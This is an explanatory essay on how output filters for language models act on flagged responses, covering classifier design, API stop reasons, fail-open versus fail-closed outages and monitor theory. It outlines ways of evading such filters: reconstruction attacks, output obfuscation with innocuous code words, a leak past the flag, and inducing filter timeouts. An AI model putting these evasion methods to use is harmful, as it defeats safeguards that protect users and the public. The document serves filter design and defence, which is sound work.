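# Halting versus Refusing in Output Filters for Language Models

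## What an output filter can do with a flagged response

An output filter checks the text a language model generates and can change or block it before or while it reaches the user. Companies that offer language models run these filters in addition to training the models to decline dangerous requests, because that training works only part of the time. People find jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past it. When a filter flags a response, it can halt, ending generation without adding an answer of its own. It can also replace the response with a refusal, rewrite the offending part, or pass the request to another model, which is called fallback. These options have quite different effects on the user and on the developer whose application sits between the user and the model.

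### From prompt to flag

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Starting from the user's prompt, it generates one token at a time, each based on all the text before it, until the response is complete or reaches a length limit. The part of the response generated so far is called the prefix. Many applications stream the response, showing the user each token or small batch of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Others hold the text back until the response is complete. The difference matters a lot for filtering, because a filter cannot take back text that the user has already read.

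Text can be checked at several points along this path. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a system in its Azure cloud service that runs both the prompt and the model's answer through a set of classifiers. For agents, models that act through outside tools, Microsoft also offers checks on what the model is about to send to a tool and what the tool sends back.

A classifier in this setting is a program that scores text, and the score can often be read as the probability that the text is harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags whatever scores above it. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives (unacceptable text that passes) but increases false positives (acceptable text that is flagged). Some products show named levels instead of the number. Microsoft's classifiers sort hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content into four severities (safe, low,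 medium and high), and the customer chooses the severity at which flagging starts. The names can mislead, because Microsoft labels the "low" setting the least restrictive even though, by its own description, that setting flags everything from low severity upward and so catches the most.

When a response streams, the filter updates its score with every token. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind at Anthropic. The researchers trained it on synthetic examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to permit and what to restrict. At each token, the classifier uses the text so far to estimate how likely the complete response is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system blocks the output and stops the stream. The system therefore acts on a prediction about an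 unfinished response, and how that response would have ended remains unknown.

### Four outcomes for one answer

Suppose a novelist asks a writing assistant for a scene in which a character breaks into a hospital's computer network. The model writes two paragraphs of harmless scene-setting, then starts to show working attack code on the character's screen. A few lines into the code, the filter's score crosses the threshold.

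If the filter halts, generation ends there. In a streaming application, the novelist sees two good paragraphs and a fragment of code, with no explanation unless the application adds one. If the application was holding the text back, the novelist may get nothing.

If the filter refuses, the novelist sees a message declining the request. The message may be a fixed sentence from the application's developer, or a model may write one for that request that explains the problem and offers to finish the scene without the code.

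Rewriting the response keeps the scene. The system might remove the code and leave the rest (redaction), or have the model generate a vaguer version of everything after the second paragraph (regeneration). The novelist may never learn that a filter changed the response.

Under fallback, the request goes to another model, usually a less capable one. If that model writes attack code, the code should be less useful to an attacker. A novelist whose scene was flagged still gets a complete scene, though it may be duller. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents an automatic version in which the response includes the name of the model that produced it.

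The halt is the worst of the four options for this novelist, although the flag was correct because the code would have worked. If the same prompt had come from someone using the novel as a pretext to get the code, the halt would have destroyed nothing of value, and a helpful refusal would mostly have shown that person what the filter blocks. The text is identical in both cases, but the right outcome depends on facts about the user and the application that a classifier's score does not contain.

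A filter can also flag a response without changing the text. Microsoft lets customers set a control on a model to "annotate" instead of "annotate and block". The developer's program then receives the classifier's finding along with the answer and can apply its own policy.

### Two meanings of "refusal"

Models also decline requests without a filter. Developers train a model to turn down certain requests by rewarding it for doing so, and it may then answer one with a sentence such as "I can't help with that", which it generates like any other text. A filter is a separate component with its own training data and threshold, and it can stop a response even when the model shows no sign of refusing. Sharma and colleagues tested their model on jailbreak attempts that they had kept out of the training data. The model refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with classifiers.

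The two mechanisms fail separately and need separate repairs, so a developer wants to know which one acted. The names in the programming interfaces (APIs) make that harder. Each reply from Anthropic's API carries a field called `stop_reason`, which is set to "refusal" when a classifier cuts off a response, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. For design purposes, this value indicates a halt, because the response need not include a message that declines anything. In September 2025, Anthropic told developers that the API added no refusal message and that they had to supply the wording for users themselves. The API has since gained a field with a policy category and a short explanation, which an application can display or ignore.

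Microsoft's field for the same event is `finish_reason`, and its value is "content_filter", which is closer to what happened. The two interfaces differ further when a filter acts before the model has written anything. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the values that a program may receive, and set beside Microsoft's they look like this:

| Event | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
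| The model finishes its answer | `end_turn` | `stop` |
| The answer reaches the length limit | `max_tokens` | `length` |
| A filter cuts off the answer | `refusal` | `content_filter` |
| A filter acts before any output | `refusal`, in a reply marked as successful | an error (HTTP 400) |

In OpenAI's *Class ChatCompletionContentPartRefusal*, a page of documentation for its Java library, a "refusal" is the message the model itself generates to decline. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, instead defines "refusal" as the intervention of a streaming classifier. It lists "contentFiltered" and "guardrailIntervened" as separate stop reasons.

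Anthropic's documentation is not entirely consistent about what `stop_reason: "refusal"` means. A table in the guide to streaming refusals lists refusals written by the model as standard text, and only classifier interventions carry the special value. In a June 2026 billing guide for one model, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that both kinds return this value and that the category field shows which classifier was responsible. But Anthropic also documents classifier refusals with an empty category, so the field can't always distinguish the two kinds. Until a developer has tested the model in question, it is prudent to take the value to mean only that no usable answer came back, for a reason not yet known.

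### How one current detector reaches its decision

The first Constitutional Classifiers used two separate models, one for the prompt and one for the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced that arrangement after testers found two ways around it. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden question across harmless-looking material, such as the return values of functions in a long piece of code, and tells the model to assemble and answer it. The prompt classifier doesn't flag the prompt because nothing in it resembles a forbidden question. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings" or telling a procedure as a riddle. A classifier that receives only the response can't decode it because the key is in the prompt.

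The remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the prompt that led to it. It first assesses the prompt, then reassesses the whole exchange as each batch of tokens arrives. In trials where people were paid to break the safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries against the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. These counts alone are weak evidence of improvement, because the old rate would have produced only about four attacks in 226,000 queries and the two systems protected different Claude models. The account of how the attacks worked is more persuasive, because a classifier that can't see the prompt is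 at a disadvantage when the prompt holds the key to a disguised answer, and adjusting its threshold can't fix that.

Exchange classification increased computation by 50% because a larger model had to process every response. The final system reduces the computation by working in two stages.

The first stage is a linear probe. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which the model uses to pick the next token and then discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

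$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and offset, and $\sigma$ converts the sum (the logit) into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's estimate for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

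A single odd token can send such a score shooting up, so the system works with a running average over recent tokens. Training raises a subtler difficulty. The labels describe whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every prefix. Take two responses that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous and the other does not. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

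$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the averaged logit and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless count for almost nothing, so it pays no penalty for a low score on the opening of a response that later goes wrong. A confident alarm in a harmless response counts heavily, which suits a system where one flag blocks everything after it.

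When the averaged score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned as an exchange classifier. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's and flags the exchange if the sum is high enough. The user sees no effect from crossing the first threshold, so the operator can set it low. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary for general readers, compares this escalation to referring a case to a manager.

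The team ran the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges that reached it. Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, and some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful.

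*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a related design from Google DeepMind, which sets two thresholds on a probe's score. A request that scores below the lower threshold passes, one that scores above the upper threshold is flagged on the score alone, and only those in between go to a full language model. The paper studies only prompts. The design is a sensible way to save compute on prompts, but if it were applied to a half-finished response, the probe could end an answer without the language model checking it.

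### What the flag leaves open

The classifier decides only whether to flag a response, and the system must then act on that decision. The trials in *Constitutional Classifiers++* varied how the system flags responses but always used blocking as the action. This step also has to be engineered, and it can fail even when the classifier flags correctly. In the first-generation trials, one tester appeared to have found an attack that worked on every question. Sharma and colleagues traced this to an implementation error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response.

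The designer of a filter therefore has to decide what should happen to flagged text, however accurate the detection is. The designer also has to decide who needs to know that the filter acted, whether that is the user waiting for an answer, the developer whose program handles the reply, or the operator who has to notice when the filter goes wrong.

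## Choosing the safe state, for a flagged response and for a filter outage

When a filter flags a response, the system has to move into a condition that its designers consider acceptable, which safety engineers call the safe state. Engineers who build machinery, secure computers and aircraft have found that stopping is safe in some systems and dangerous in others. Silence may therefore not always be the right choice for a chatbot, though it is the obvious one because text that nobody receives can't hurt anyone. The engineers' methods for telling the two kinds of system apart apply fairly well to text, and they also help in deciding what to do with responses while the filter itself is down.

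### The safe state of a machine

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the IEC 61508 standards, which cover the electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plant safe. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the standards' definitions, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk and a safe state as the state of the equipment under control when safety is achieved. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace hazards, gives the example of a sensor that detects a machine running too fast and signals a programmable controller, which cuts the power to the motor. A separate diagnostic device can also switch the machine off, so it can be stopped even when the controller is faulty.

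The definition concerns the motor's condition, not the controller's. For an output filter, the conversation, including the person reading it, corresponds to the motor. A halt leaves the software in an orderly state, but the reader may still be in danger.

IEC adds that equipment may pass through intermediate safe states on the way to the final one, and that some safe states last only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. *Safe State*, an entry in the drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, includes a further note from a 2013 technical report by the standards body ISO. According to the note, a state that is safe for one safety function may make a different hazard more likely, and the limit on spurious trips, which are shutdowns without a real danger, should then allow for the added risk. A filter's spurious trip is a false positive, which deprives the user of an answer and in some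 conversations may also reduce safety.

IEC left the concept of "fail-safe", a design in which a failure leads to the safe state, out of its 1997 draft standard because the concept suits fairly simple systems with well-defined failure modes and the standard also covers complex ones. In the 2010 edition, IEC accepted fail-safe principles where a design meets the standard's other requirements. The 2025 draft of a third edition, which may change, adds definitions for artificial intelligence. The original caution suits language models, which are complex and fail in ways that nobody can list in advance. A claim that a filter is fail-safe therefore means little until someone names the failure and the state it leads to.

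### Fail-stop: halting before the error shows

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) gave stopping a stricter meaning in computer science. A fail-stop processor halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. For example, when two disks hold the same data and one goes dead, the system reads from the other. If the faulty disk instead keeps running and returns corrupted data, the system may use that data without any sign of trouble.

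A year later, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, broke the idea into three properties:

- The processor halts instead of making an error that other processors could see.
- Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
- Part of its storage survives the failure, and the others can read it.

The last two properties are needed because halting alone is not enough for a system that must deliver its output on time. Another processor has to take over, so it must be able to detect that the first has stopped and determine how far it got.

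Schneider also worked out how much hardware such a processor needs. No finite amount can provide the three properties under every combination of failures, so the design holds only for up to $k$ failures. It runs $k+1$ copies of the program and keeps $2k+1$ copies of the protected storage, each on its own processor. For one failure, that means two copies of the program and three of the storage. Errors can become visible only through the storage, so the storage processes compare the two programs' requests at each write. If the requests differ, the storage processes halt both programs, record the failure and accept no further changes. Comparing two copies of the program is enough to detect an error, but not to tell which copy is right. The storage needs three copies so that other processors can still get the correct value by majority after one fails.

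An output filter can come close to this design if it sits where text leaves the system and releases only text it has checked. A system that shows tokens before checking them is not fail-stop, however quickly it halts, because the user has already seen the error. The second property requires an explicit stop signal that the application can read. The third requires a saved record of the conversation, so that a fallback model or a human can continue it.

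### Fail-safe defaults: when in doubt, deny

In security, the safe state has traditionally been the one in which the user gets nothing. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this principle in 1975 in a list of rules for protecting information in computers, which Massacci reprints and questions in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*. Under the rule, called fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, who soon complain, whereas one that looks for reasons to exclude people tends to let the wrong ones in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

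Many output filters work by exclusion, meaning that text passes unless the classifier finds something wrong with it. The 1975 argument suggests requiring a positive clearance before release. This would not make the classifier more accurate, but text would be withheld whenever the classifier crashed, timed out or lost its connection. A filter that works by exclusion releases the text in those cases because it treats a missing verdict as a clean one.

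Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates the default with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency. The example is more informative than the slogan "deny by default" because the door blocks people in only one direction. A door locked from both sides would keep thieves out just as well, but it would trap customers in a fire.

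Massacci's objection to the slogan is similar. He argues that calling denial safe assumes, without saying so, that people use the system to obtain information, so a failed request leaves them no worse off. That assumption fails when software controls physical things. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The heaters kept restarting in failed attempts to restore the connection until the heating shut down, and residents had a freezing week before manual intervention fixed it. Massacci reads the 2019 crash of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in the same way. The pilots tried to take control back from the anti-stall software, which was acting on faulty sensor readings, but they could not, and the aircraft dived.

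Massacci's objection can apply even to a chatbot, which only delivers information. The old assumption fits the novelist from the earlier example well, since a refused scene leaves the novelist no worse off than before asking. It fits less well when someone's next action depends on the answer. A parent who asks what to do about a swallowed battery and is refused has lost time, and may have asked the chatbot instead of calling a poison service.

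### Fail-operational: systems that can't simply stop

An aircraft in flight has no safe off state. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a flight-control computer designed for this situation. If a computer failed on an airliner of the time, the crew could take over its job or do without it, perhaps by diverting to another airport. But NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by having much less natural stability, and these would need working computers for the whole flight.

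In SIFT, several processors, usually three, carry out each critical task independently. A processor that needs a result reads all the copies over separate connections and uses the value that two out of three agree on, so one faulty processor can't corrupt the result. The system logs each disagreement, and a supervising program uses the log to identify the faulty processor and move its work elsewhere. The aircraft can then survive another failure if enough good processors remain. The number of copies can also vary with a task's importance at that moment, which saves computing power for the tasks that matter most.

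A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a failure. In automatic landing, the right response to a failure can depend on when it happens. Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* describes a system that can complete the approach and landing automatically after a failure below the "alert height". If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew abandons the approach and climbs away, but close to the ground it is safer to finish the landing.

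Only part of this applies to text generation. Three copies of a language model would rarely write the same sentence, so a system can't take a majority vote on their answers as SIFT does on numbers, but it can take one on whether three filters flag a text. A spare filter is enough to handle outages, provided that a broken filter visibly gives no verdict instead of a wrong one. The same is true of processors in Schneider's analysis, where an application that needs $N$ fail-stop processors can survive $f$ failures with $N+f$ of them.

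### When silence is safe

Together, these ideas give three conditions under which stopping a response is a safe state. The text already released must be harmless, the recipient must be able to tell that the system stopped the response, and the missing remainder must not endanger anyone.

The first condition, that the output already released is harmless when the system halts, comes from fail-stop design. A system that checks the whole response before release meets it, except when the filter misses harmful material. A streaming system meets it only if no harmful material was released before the filter detected it, and if cutting the response short doesn't itself cause harm. Half a set of first-aid steps, for example, may be worse than none. An agent faces the equivalent problem with actions if it is halted after deleting a file but before writing the replacement.

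The second condition matters for people as well as programs. A person who sees a paragraph break off may assume that the connection failed and try again, or may take the fragment for the whole answer, which is the worse mistake when the missing part was a warning. A program can make either mistake much faster. Developers can easily meet this condition by showing a notice and returning a stop reason that the program checks.

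The third condition depends on the recipient's situation, which a content classifier does not measure. Requests for a poem, a recipe or a meeting summary almost always meet the condition, but some medical questions and some messages from people who are frightened or in danger do not.

### A user in a suicidal crisis

Suppose someone tells a general-purpose chatbot that they want to die. The model begins a careful reply, acknowledges the message and starts to write a question about whether they are planning to hurt themselves. The self-harm filter then flags the exchange, and the text stops partway through the question.

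The halt may well meet the first condition, since the released sentences were kind and harmless. It probably fails the second, because a broken sentence explains nothing. It fails the third outright, because the person had reached out and lost a reply that might have pointed them to help. They may take the silence as a rejection.

The filter in this story may be working as intended. Microsoft defines its self-harm category as language about physical actions intended to injure or kill oneself, and both a person's message and a supportive reply may have to use such language. Müller (2025) reported in *Azure OpenAI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, that the self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of clinical psychology sessions that licensed clinicians needed to document. This is one complaint from professionals about transcription, so it doesn't show how often the filter interrupts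 a person in crisis.

The person's experience also depends on whether the filter flags their message or the model's answer. If it flags their message, Microsoft's service returns an error, and the documentation advises developers to "Modify the prompt and try again." That advice is sensible for a programmer, but a suicidal person who saw it would be told to reword a plea for help. If the filter flags the model's answer in an application that doesn't stream, the service normally returns no text, and the developer has to decide what to display.

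A better safe state for this user is a short message that the operator wrote in advance with help from people who know crisis work. It would say that the person can get help now, give the local emergency number and a crisis line, and leave the conversation open. It needs no filter when it is sent because people have already checked every word. In IEC's terms, the message is an intermediate safe state, and the final one might be contact with a human. The risk continues after the message appears, so the user may be safe only as long as someone stays involved.

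The risk that a model might say something dangerous to a suicidal person is a good reason to withhold the flagged text, but not to send nothing in its place. Someone who feigned a crisis to get around the filter would receive only a phone number. False alarms are a drawback, because a novelist writing about suicide will find the message intrusive. An operator can make it less intrusive by showing it alongside an answer that has passed the filter.

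This argument shows that a bare halt fails the definition of a safe state for such a user, but not how much harm abrupt refusals do or which wording helps most. An operator should settle those questions with clinical evidence, not by analogy with motors. Legal duties towards users in crisis also vary by jurisdiction, and the operator needs to build them into the message and whatever follows it.

### When the filter itself is down

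The filter itself can crash, lose its network connection or respond too slowly, leaving the system with a response but no verdict. A fail-open system then releases the response unchecked, and a fail-closed system withholds it. Massacci notes that a US Department of Homeland Security catalogue of security measures requires organizations to choose between the two but doesn't explain how.

According to an April 2026 copy of its documentation, Microsoft's Azure filter fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time. The reply arrives with the usual success code, HTTP 200, and a normal finish reason. The only sign of the outage is an error object among the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for it. A June 2026 page on the company's guardrails doesn't mention outages,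 so developers should confirm the current behavior before relying on it. They should also ask any other vendor what happens when its filter crashes and, separately, what happens when it times out.

This default is the reverse of the protection system described in the ILO Encyclopaedia, in which a diagnostic device can switch the machine off. It also illustrates Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about exclusion. In Microsoft's documented reply format for an ordinary call, an answer that passes every filter carries no moderation details. A program that looks only for flagged content will therefore treat an unchecked answer as one that passed, unless it also checks for the error object. Microsoft's annotations also label safe content, so a program that receives these labels could release an answer only when it is labelled safe.

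Developers can make a fail-open service fail closed in their own application. The program holds the answer, checks for the error object and withholds the text if it finds one. In a streaming application, it has to hold each segment until its filter result arrives, which adds delay. Developers can't switch off Microsoft's filter to test this, but they can feed their program a copy of the documented outage reply and see what it displays. Detecting a real outage is a separate monitoring problem.

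During a filter outage, a fail-closed system should show a message such as "This service is temporarily unavailable, please try again in a few minutes." "I can't help with that" would wrongly suggest that the user asked for something forbidden. Retrying is useful after an outage, but after a genuine flag, automatic retries mostly give the model more chances to produce text that gets past the filter. The application therefore needs to distinguish the two events, even if both end with no answer.

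### What an outage costs

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, or 300 million over 30 days. The model and the filter are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The model answers 299.7 million requests, and the filter is down for 0.1% of those, or 299,700 answers. If traffic is even, this corresponds to about 43 minutes of filter downtime in the month.

If the system fails closed, it loses roughly 300,000 answers in addition to the 300,000 lost to the model's own outages, and availability falls from 99.9% to about 99.8%. If it fails open, it loses no further answers but releases those 300,000 unchecked. At a harmful rate of 1 in 100,000, about three of them would be harmful. That rate should count only harmful text that a working filter would have caught, because the rest would have got through anyway.

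On these numbers, failing closed sacrifices about 100,000 answers to stop one harmful one. More generally, let $h$ be the share of answers that are harmful, $C_h$ the cost of releasing a harmful answer and $C_b$ the cost of withholding an acceptable one. Failing closed is the cheaper policy when

$$h\,C_h > (1-h)\,C_b$$

The amount of traffic and the length of the outage don't appear in the formula because they scale both sides equally. They affect how much the choice matters, but not which option is better. Few operators would give up 100,000 useful answers to prevent one insulting answer, but nearly all would do so to prevent one that gives working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands.

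Three answers in 300,000 may be far too low an estimate during an outage, because the rate of 1 in 100,000 describes ordinary traffic rather than attacks. Microsoft's statement covers filters that are too slow as well as filters that are down, so someone who found a kind of request that reliably makes the filter time out could get unchecked answers whenever they liked. This is conjecture, but a thousand such requests with a 50% success rate would yield 500 harmful answers. Failing open on timeouts gives attackers a reason to look for slow inputs. Failing closed removes that reason, though it may let them deny service to others by overloading the filter.

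The assumption of independence can overstate or understate the effect of an outage. If the model and the filter share a data center and go down together, there are no answers to release or withhold, so the choice hardly matters. If the filter tends to fail under heavy load, outages come at the busiest times. At twice the average traffic, an outage doubles the number of answers that are withheld or released unchecked.

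Outages can also block more answers than normal filtering does. At the 0.05% rate from Anthropic's shadow trial, a filter would flag about 150,000 of these 300 million requests. A fail-closed filter with 99.9% availability would block twice that many during outages. An operator that has already worked to reduce false positives may therefore gain more from improving the filter's availability than its accuracy.

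### Between open and closed

The operator can also prepare a small, weaker backup filter for outages. Suppose the backup is available 99.9% of the time, catches 80% of harmful answers and flags 1% of all answers. The main filter's outage leaves about 300,000 answers to check. The backup withholds about 3,000 of them, and another 300 arrive while both filters are down, few enough for the system to withhold them all. On average, about 0.6 harmful answers get through instead of three.

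The backup helps only if it survives whatever brought down the main filter. A second filter on the same servers, with the same faulty update, is likely to fail at the same time. SIFT's designers let different processors run the same task at slightly different times, so that a brief disturbance was less likely to corrupt every copy in the same way. A filter operator can similarly run the backup in another location and update it on a different day.

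In a two-stage filter like Anthropic's, the first-stage probe can serve as a backup when only the larger classifier is down. The system can withhold whatever the probe would have escalated and release the rest. It would have released those responses on a normal day too, because the larger classifier sees only what the probe escalates. At the 5.5% escalation rate from Anthropic's trial, the system would withhold roughly 16,500 answers during the outage instead of 300,000. This is probably the best option for an operator with such a design, although it doesn't help when the probe's own software fails.

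A short hold suits brief interruptions. The 43 minutes of monthly downtime could be one long incident or some 2,600 stalls of a second each. Waiting up to five seconds for a verdict turns nearly all the short stalls into small delays but barely affects the long incident. At 10 million requests a day, about 580 answers pile up in five seconds, and the filter needs spare capacity to clear them while new ones arrive. The hold also needs a time limit, as in SIFT, which used time-outs to keep a unit from waiting forever for a signal that never came. When the limit expires, the system still has to fail open or closed.

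The operator can also close only the high-risk categories. If 2% of requests concern subjects such as weapons or dangerous chemistry, and these produce 90% of the harmful answers, closing that 2% blocks about 6,000 answers and lets through 0.3 harmful ones on average. The table compares the options. The first two rows use the worked example's assumptions, and the others add the illustrative figures above or, for the two-stage filter, the rate from the trial.

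| Policy during the filter outage | Further answers lost in 30 days | Harmful answers released |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | about 300,000 | 0 |
| Fail open | 0 | 3 |
| Simpler backup filter | about 3,300 | 0.6 |
| Probe alone, in a two-stage filter | about 16,500 | no more than on a normal day |
| Close high-risk categories only | about 6,000 | 0.3 |

Closing by category is difficult in practice because the component that normally recognizes dangerous subjects has failed. The system needs another signal that is still available during the outage. The most robust is the application's purpose, since a recipe assistant and a chemistry assistant can be given different settings in advance. A word list is another option, but people who disguise their requests will get past it.

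The self-harm category needs separate treatment during a filter outage. Letting responses through exposes vulnerable people to unchecked text, and blocking them in the usual way leaves those people with no reply, which is what makes a bare halt unsafe. Showing the prewritten crisis message avoids both problems. If the application stores the message locally, with a simple rule for when to show it, the message still works when the filter or the model is down.

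## Testing whether a safe continuation exists

A filter may flag an unfinished response that one more sentence would make acceptable, or one that no ending could fix. A designer who can tell these cases apart has a better basis for choosing between halting, refusing and rewriting than the classifier's score alone.

### Could it end well, and will it?

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ the prefix. Let $A(x)$ be the set of complete responses to that prompt that the operator would accept. A text $z$ is a safe continuation of $y$ if

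$$yz \in A(x)$$

where $yz$ means $y$ followed by $z$, and $z$ may be empty. Nobody can list the members of $A(x)$. It stands for the operator's policy, which the classifier approximates.

A safe continuation exists if at least one such $z$ does, whoever might write it. How likely the model is to write one is a separate matter:

$$V(x,y) = P_\pi\big(yZ \in A(x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $Z$ is the ending it would generate if nobody interfered. If $V$ is above zero, a safe continuation exists, but $V$ can still be close to zero. Suppose a response begins "Sure, here is how to switch off your neighbour's burglar alarm:". A person could finish it with "ask your neighbour to do it", but a model that has written that opening will nearly always go on to explain the wiring.

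A designer who treats a low $V$ as proof that no safe continuation exists will halt answers that one added sentence would have made safe. Letting the model continue just because a safe continuation exists is the opposite mistake, since the model may not produce it. $V$ also depends on which model continues the text, whereas the existence of a safe continuation depends only on the text and the policy.

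### A filter that can always stop

If the filter may end the text at any point, a safe continuation exists whenever the prefix is acceptable as it stands, because the empty continuation is always available. If the filter may also append a refusal, a safe continuation also exists whenever the prefix followed by the refusal is acceptable. The designer can therefore check whether the prefix has already become unacceptable instead of searching through possible endings.

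Suppose a dangerous procedure has five steps, and a policy accepts a response containing at most two of them. After the second step, the filter can still satisfy the policy by halting or refusing. After the fourth, every response that begins with this text contains at least four steps and violates the policy, even if it ends with "I can't help with that."

The filter should still stop there, because the fifth step has not yet been revealed. Membership of $A(x)$ is all or nothing, but harm comes in degrees. Stopping prevents most of the harm if the fifth step is the difficult one, and very little if any textbook contains it.

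The relevant prefix is the text the user has received. If the application holds its output in a buffer, the user has received nothing, so a refusal is a safe continuation even after the model has generated all five steps. After the same flag, a streaming application can therefore have no safe continuation while a buffered one has several.

A prefix can also be unacceptable only because it stops too early, as when a response gives half a set of first-aid steps. Adding a notice that the instructions are incomplete can fix this, so the ability to append text is useful even in a filter that mostly halts.

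### When the format leaves no room

Some applications can't accept a refusal at all. A hospital program might ask a model for drug orders in JSON, a text format made of named fields, under a fixed schema that requires a drug and a dose above zero. Software can enforce the schema during generation by permitting only tokens that keep the output valid. Suppose the patient is allergic to penicillin and the model has written:

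`{"drug": "penicillin", "dose_mg":`

This prefix contains only the name of a drug so far, but it has no safe continuation within the schema. The schema allows only a positive number next, and every positive number completes a dangerous order. A refusal would break the format, and a halt would leave a fragment that the program can't read.

The designer can include a way to decline in the schema, but its position matters because the model writes from left to right. A `status` field at the start, with the values "ok" and "declined", helps only until the model has written "ok". If the schema allows an empty dose, the model can still decline until it starts writing the number. A final field that withdraws the order lets the model decline at the end, provided that the program reads the whole object before acting on it. The filter can also halt before the object is complete and report a stop reason.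 The program must then treat a missing order as a normal outcome, or it may crash or retry until it gets a number.

### What halting and editing can enforce

Computer security has a general theory of what an outside monitor can achieve. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), characterized the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it when a violation is about to happen. Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result as two conditions. The sequence of actions must contain enough information to tell whether the program complies, and a sequence that complies must contain nothing bad at any earlier point. For finite texts, the latter condition means that

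$$w \in P \;\Rightarrow\; \text{every prefix of } w \text{ is in } P$$

where $P$ is the set of texts that comply. The theory calls such policies safety properties, which is a narrower meaning than the everyday one.

A ban on printing credit card numbers meets both conditions. If an answer contains no card number, neither does any beginning of it, so a monitor can enforce the ban exactly by halting the output just before a card number is complete.

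Suppose a rule requires every drug dose to come with a warning. An answer that complies may give the dose one sentence before the warning, so one of its prefixes violates the rule. If a monitor that can only halt stops the output before the dose, it blocks answers that would have included the warning. If it lets the dose through, the model may finish without a warning, and halting can no longer prevent the violation.

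A rule requiring a chatbot to give men and women equally good career advice fails for a different reason. No single answer shows a breach, so the operator has to run an audit that compares many answers.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can do more than terminate a program. An edit automaton can also suppress some of the program's actions while it keeps running, and insert actions of its own. It can therefore enforce the rule about doses by holding back the sentence with the dose until the warning arrives, or by inserting a standard warning itself.

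Each response of an output filter uses one or more of these operations. A halt is termination. A refusal from the filter is termination plus insertion, plus suppression of the draft if the application has been holding it. Redaction is suppression, and regeneration is suppression followed by the insertion of new text. Suppression works only on text that has not yet reached the reader, so after the fourth step of the procedure has appeared on the screen, a streaming filter can use only termination and insertion.

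A useful guarantee for a monitor that can edit text must also limit how often the monitor changes text that was already acceptable. Without that limit, a monitor that replaced every answer with "Hello" would satisfy both the ban on card numbers and the rule about doses.

### A monitor with a fallback policy

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply ideas from control theory to agents that drive cars, spend money or advise people. Such agents can't always stop safely, so their guardrail tests whether a way back to safety exists.

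The designer first defines a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far a state of the world $s$ is from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. For an agent that must keep a user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, the margin is the balance minus that cost. The value of the agent's situation is then

$$V^{\text{safe}}(z) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{t \ge 0}\, \ell(s_t)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the agent's internal summary of what it has observed and done. The minimum is the agent's closest approach to failure under a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. The maximum selects the policy that stays furthest from failure. If the value is zero or more, at least one policy avoids failure indefinitely. This is the same existence test as before, applied to policies instead of texts.

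The safety filter built on this value has three parts. The safety monitor scores a proposed action $a$:

$$Q(z,a) = \min\big\{\ell(s_+),\; \mathbb{E}[V^{\text{safe}}(z_+)]\big\}$$
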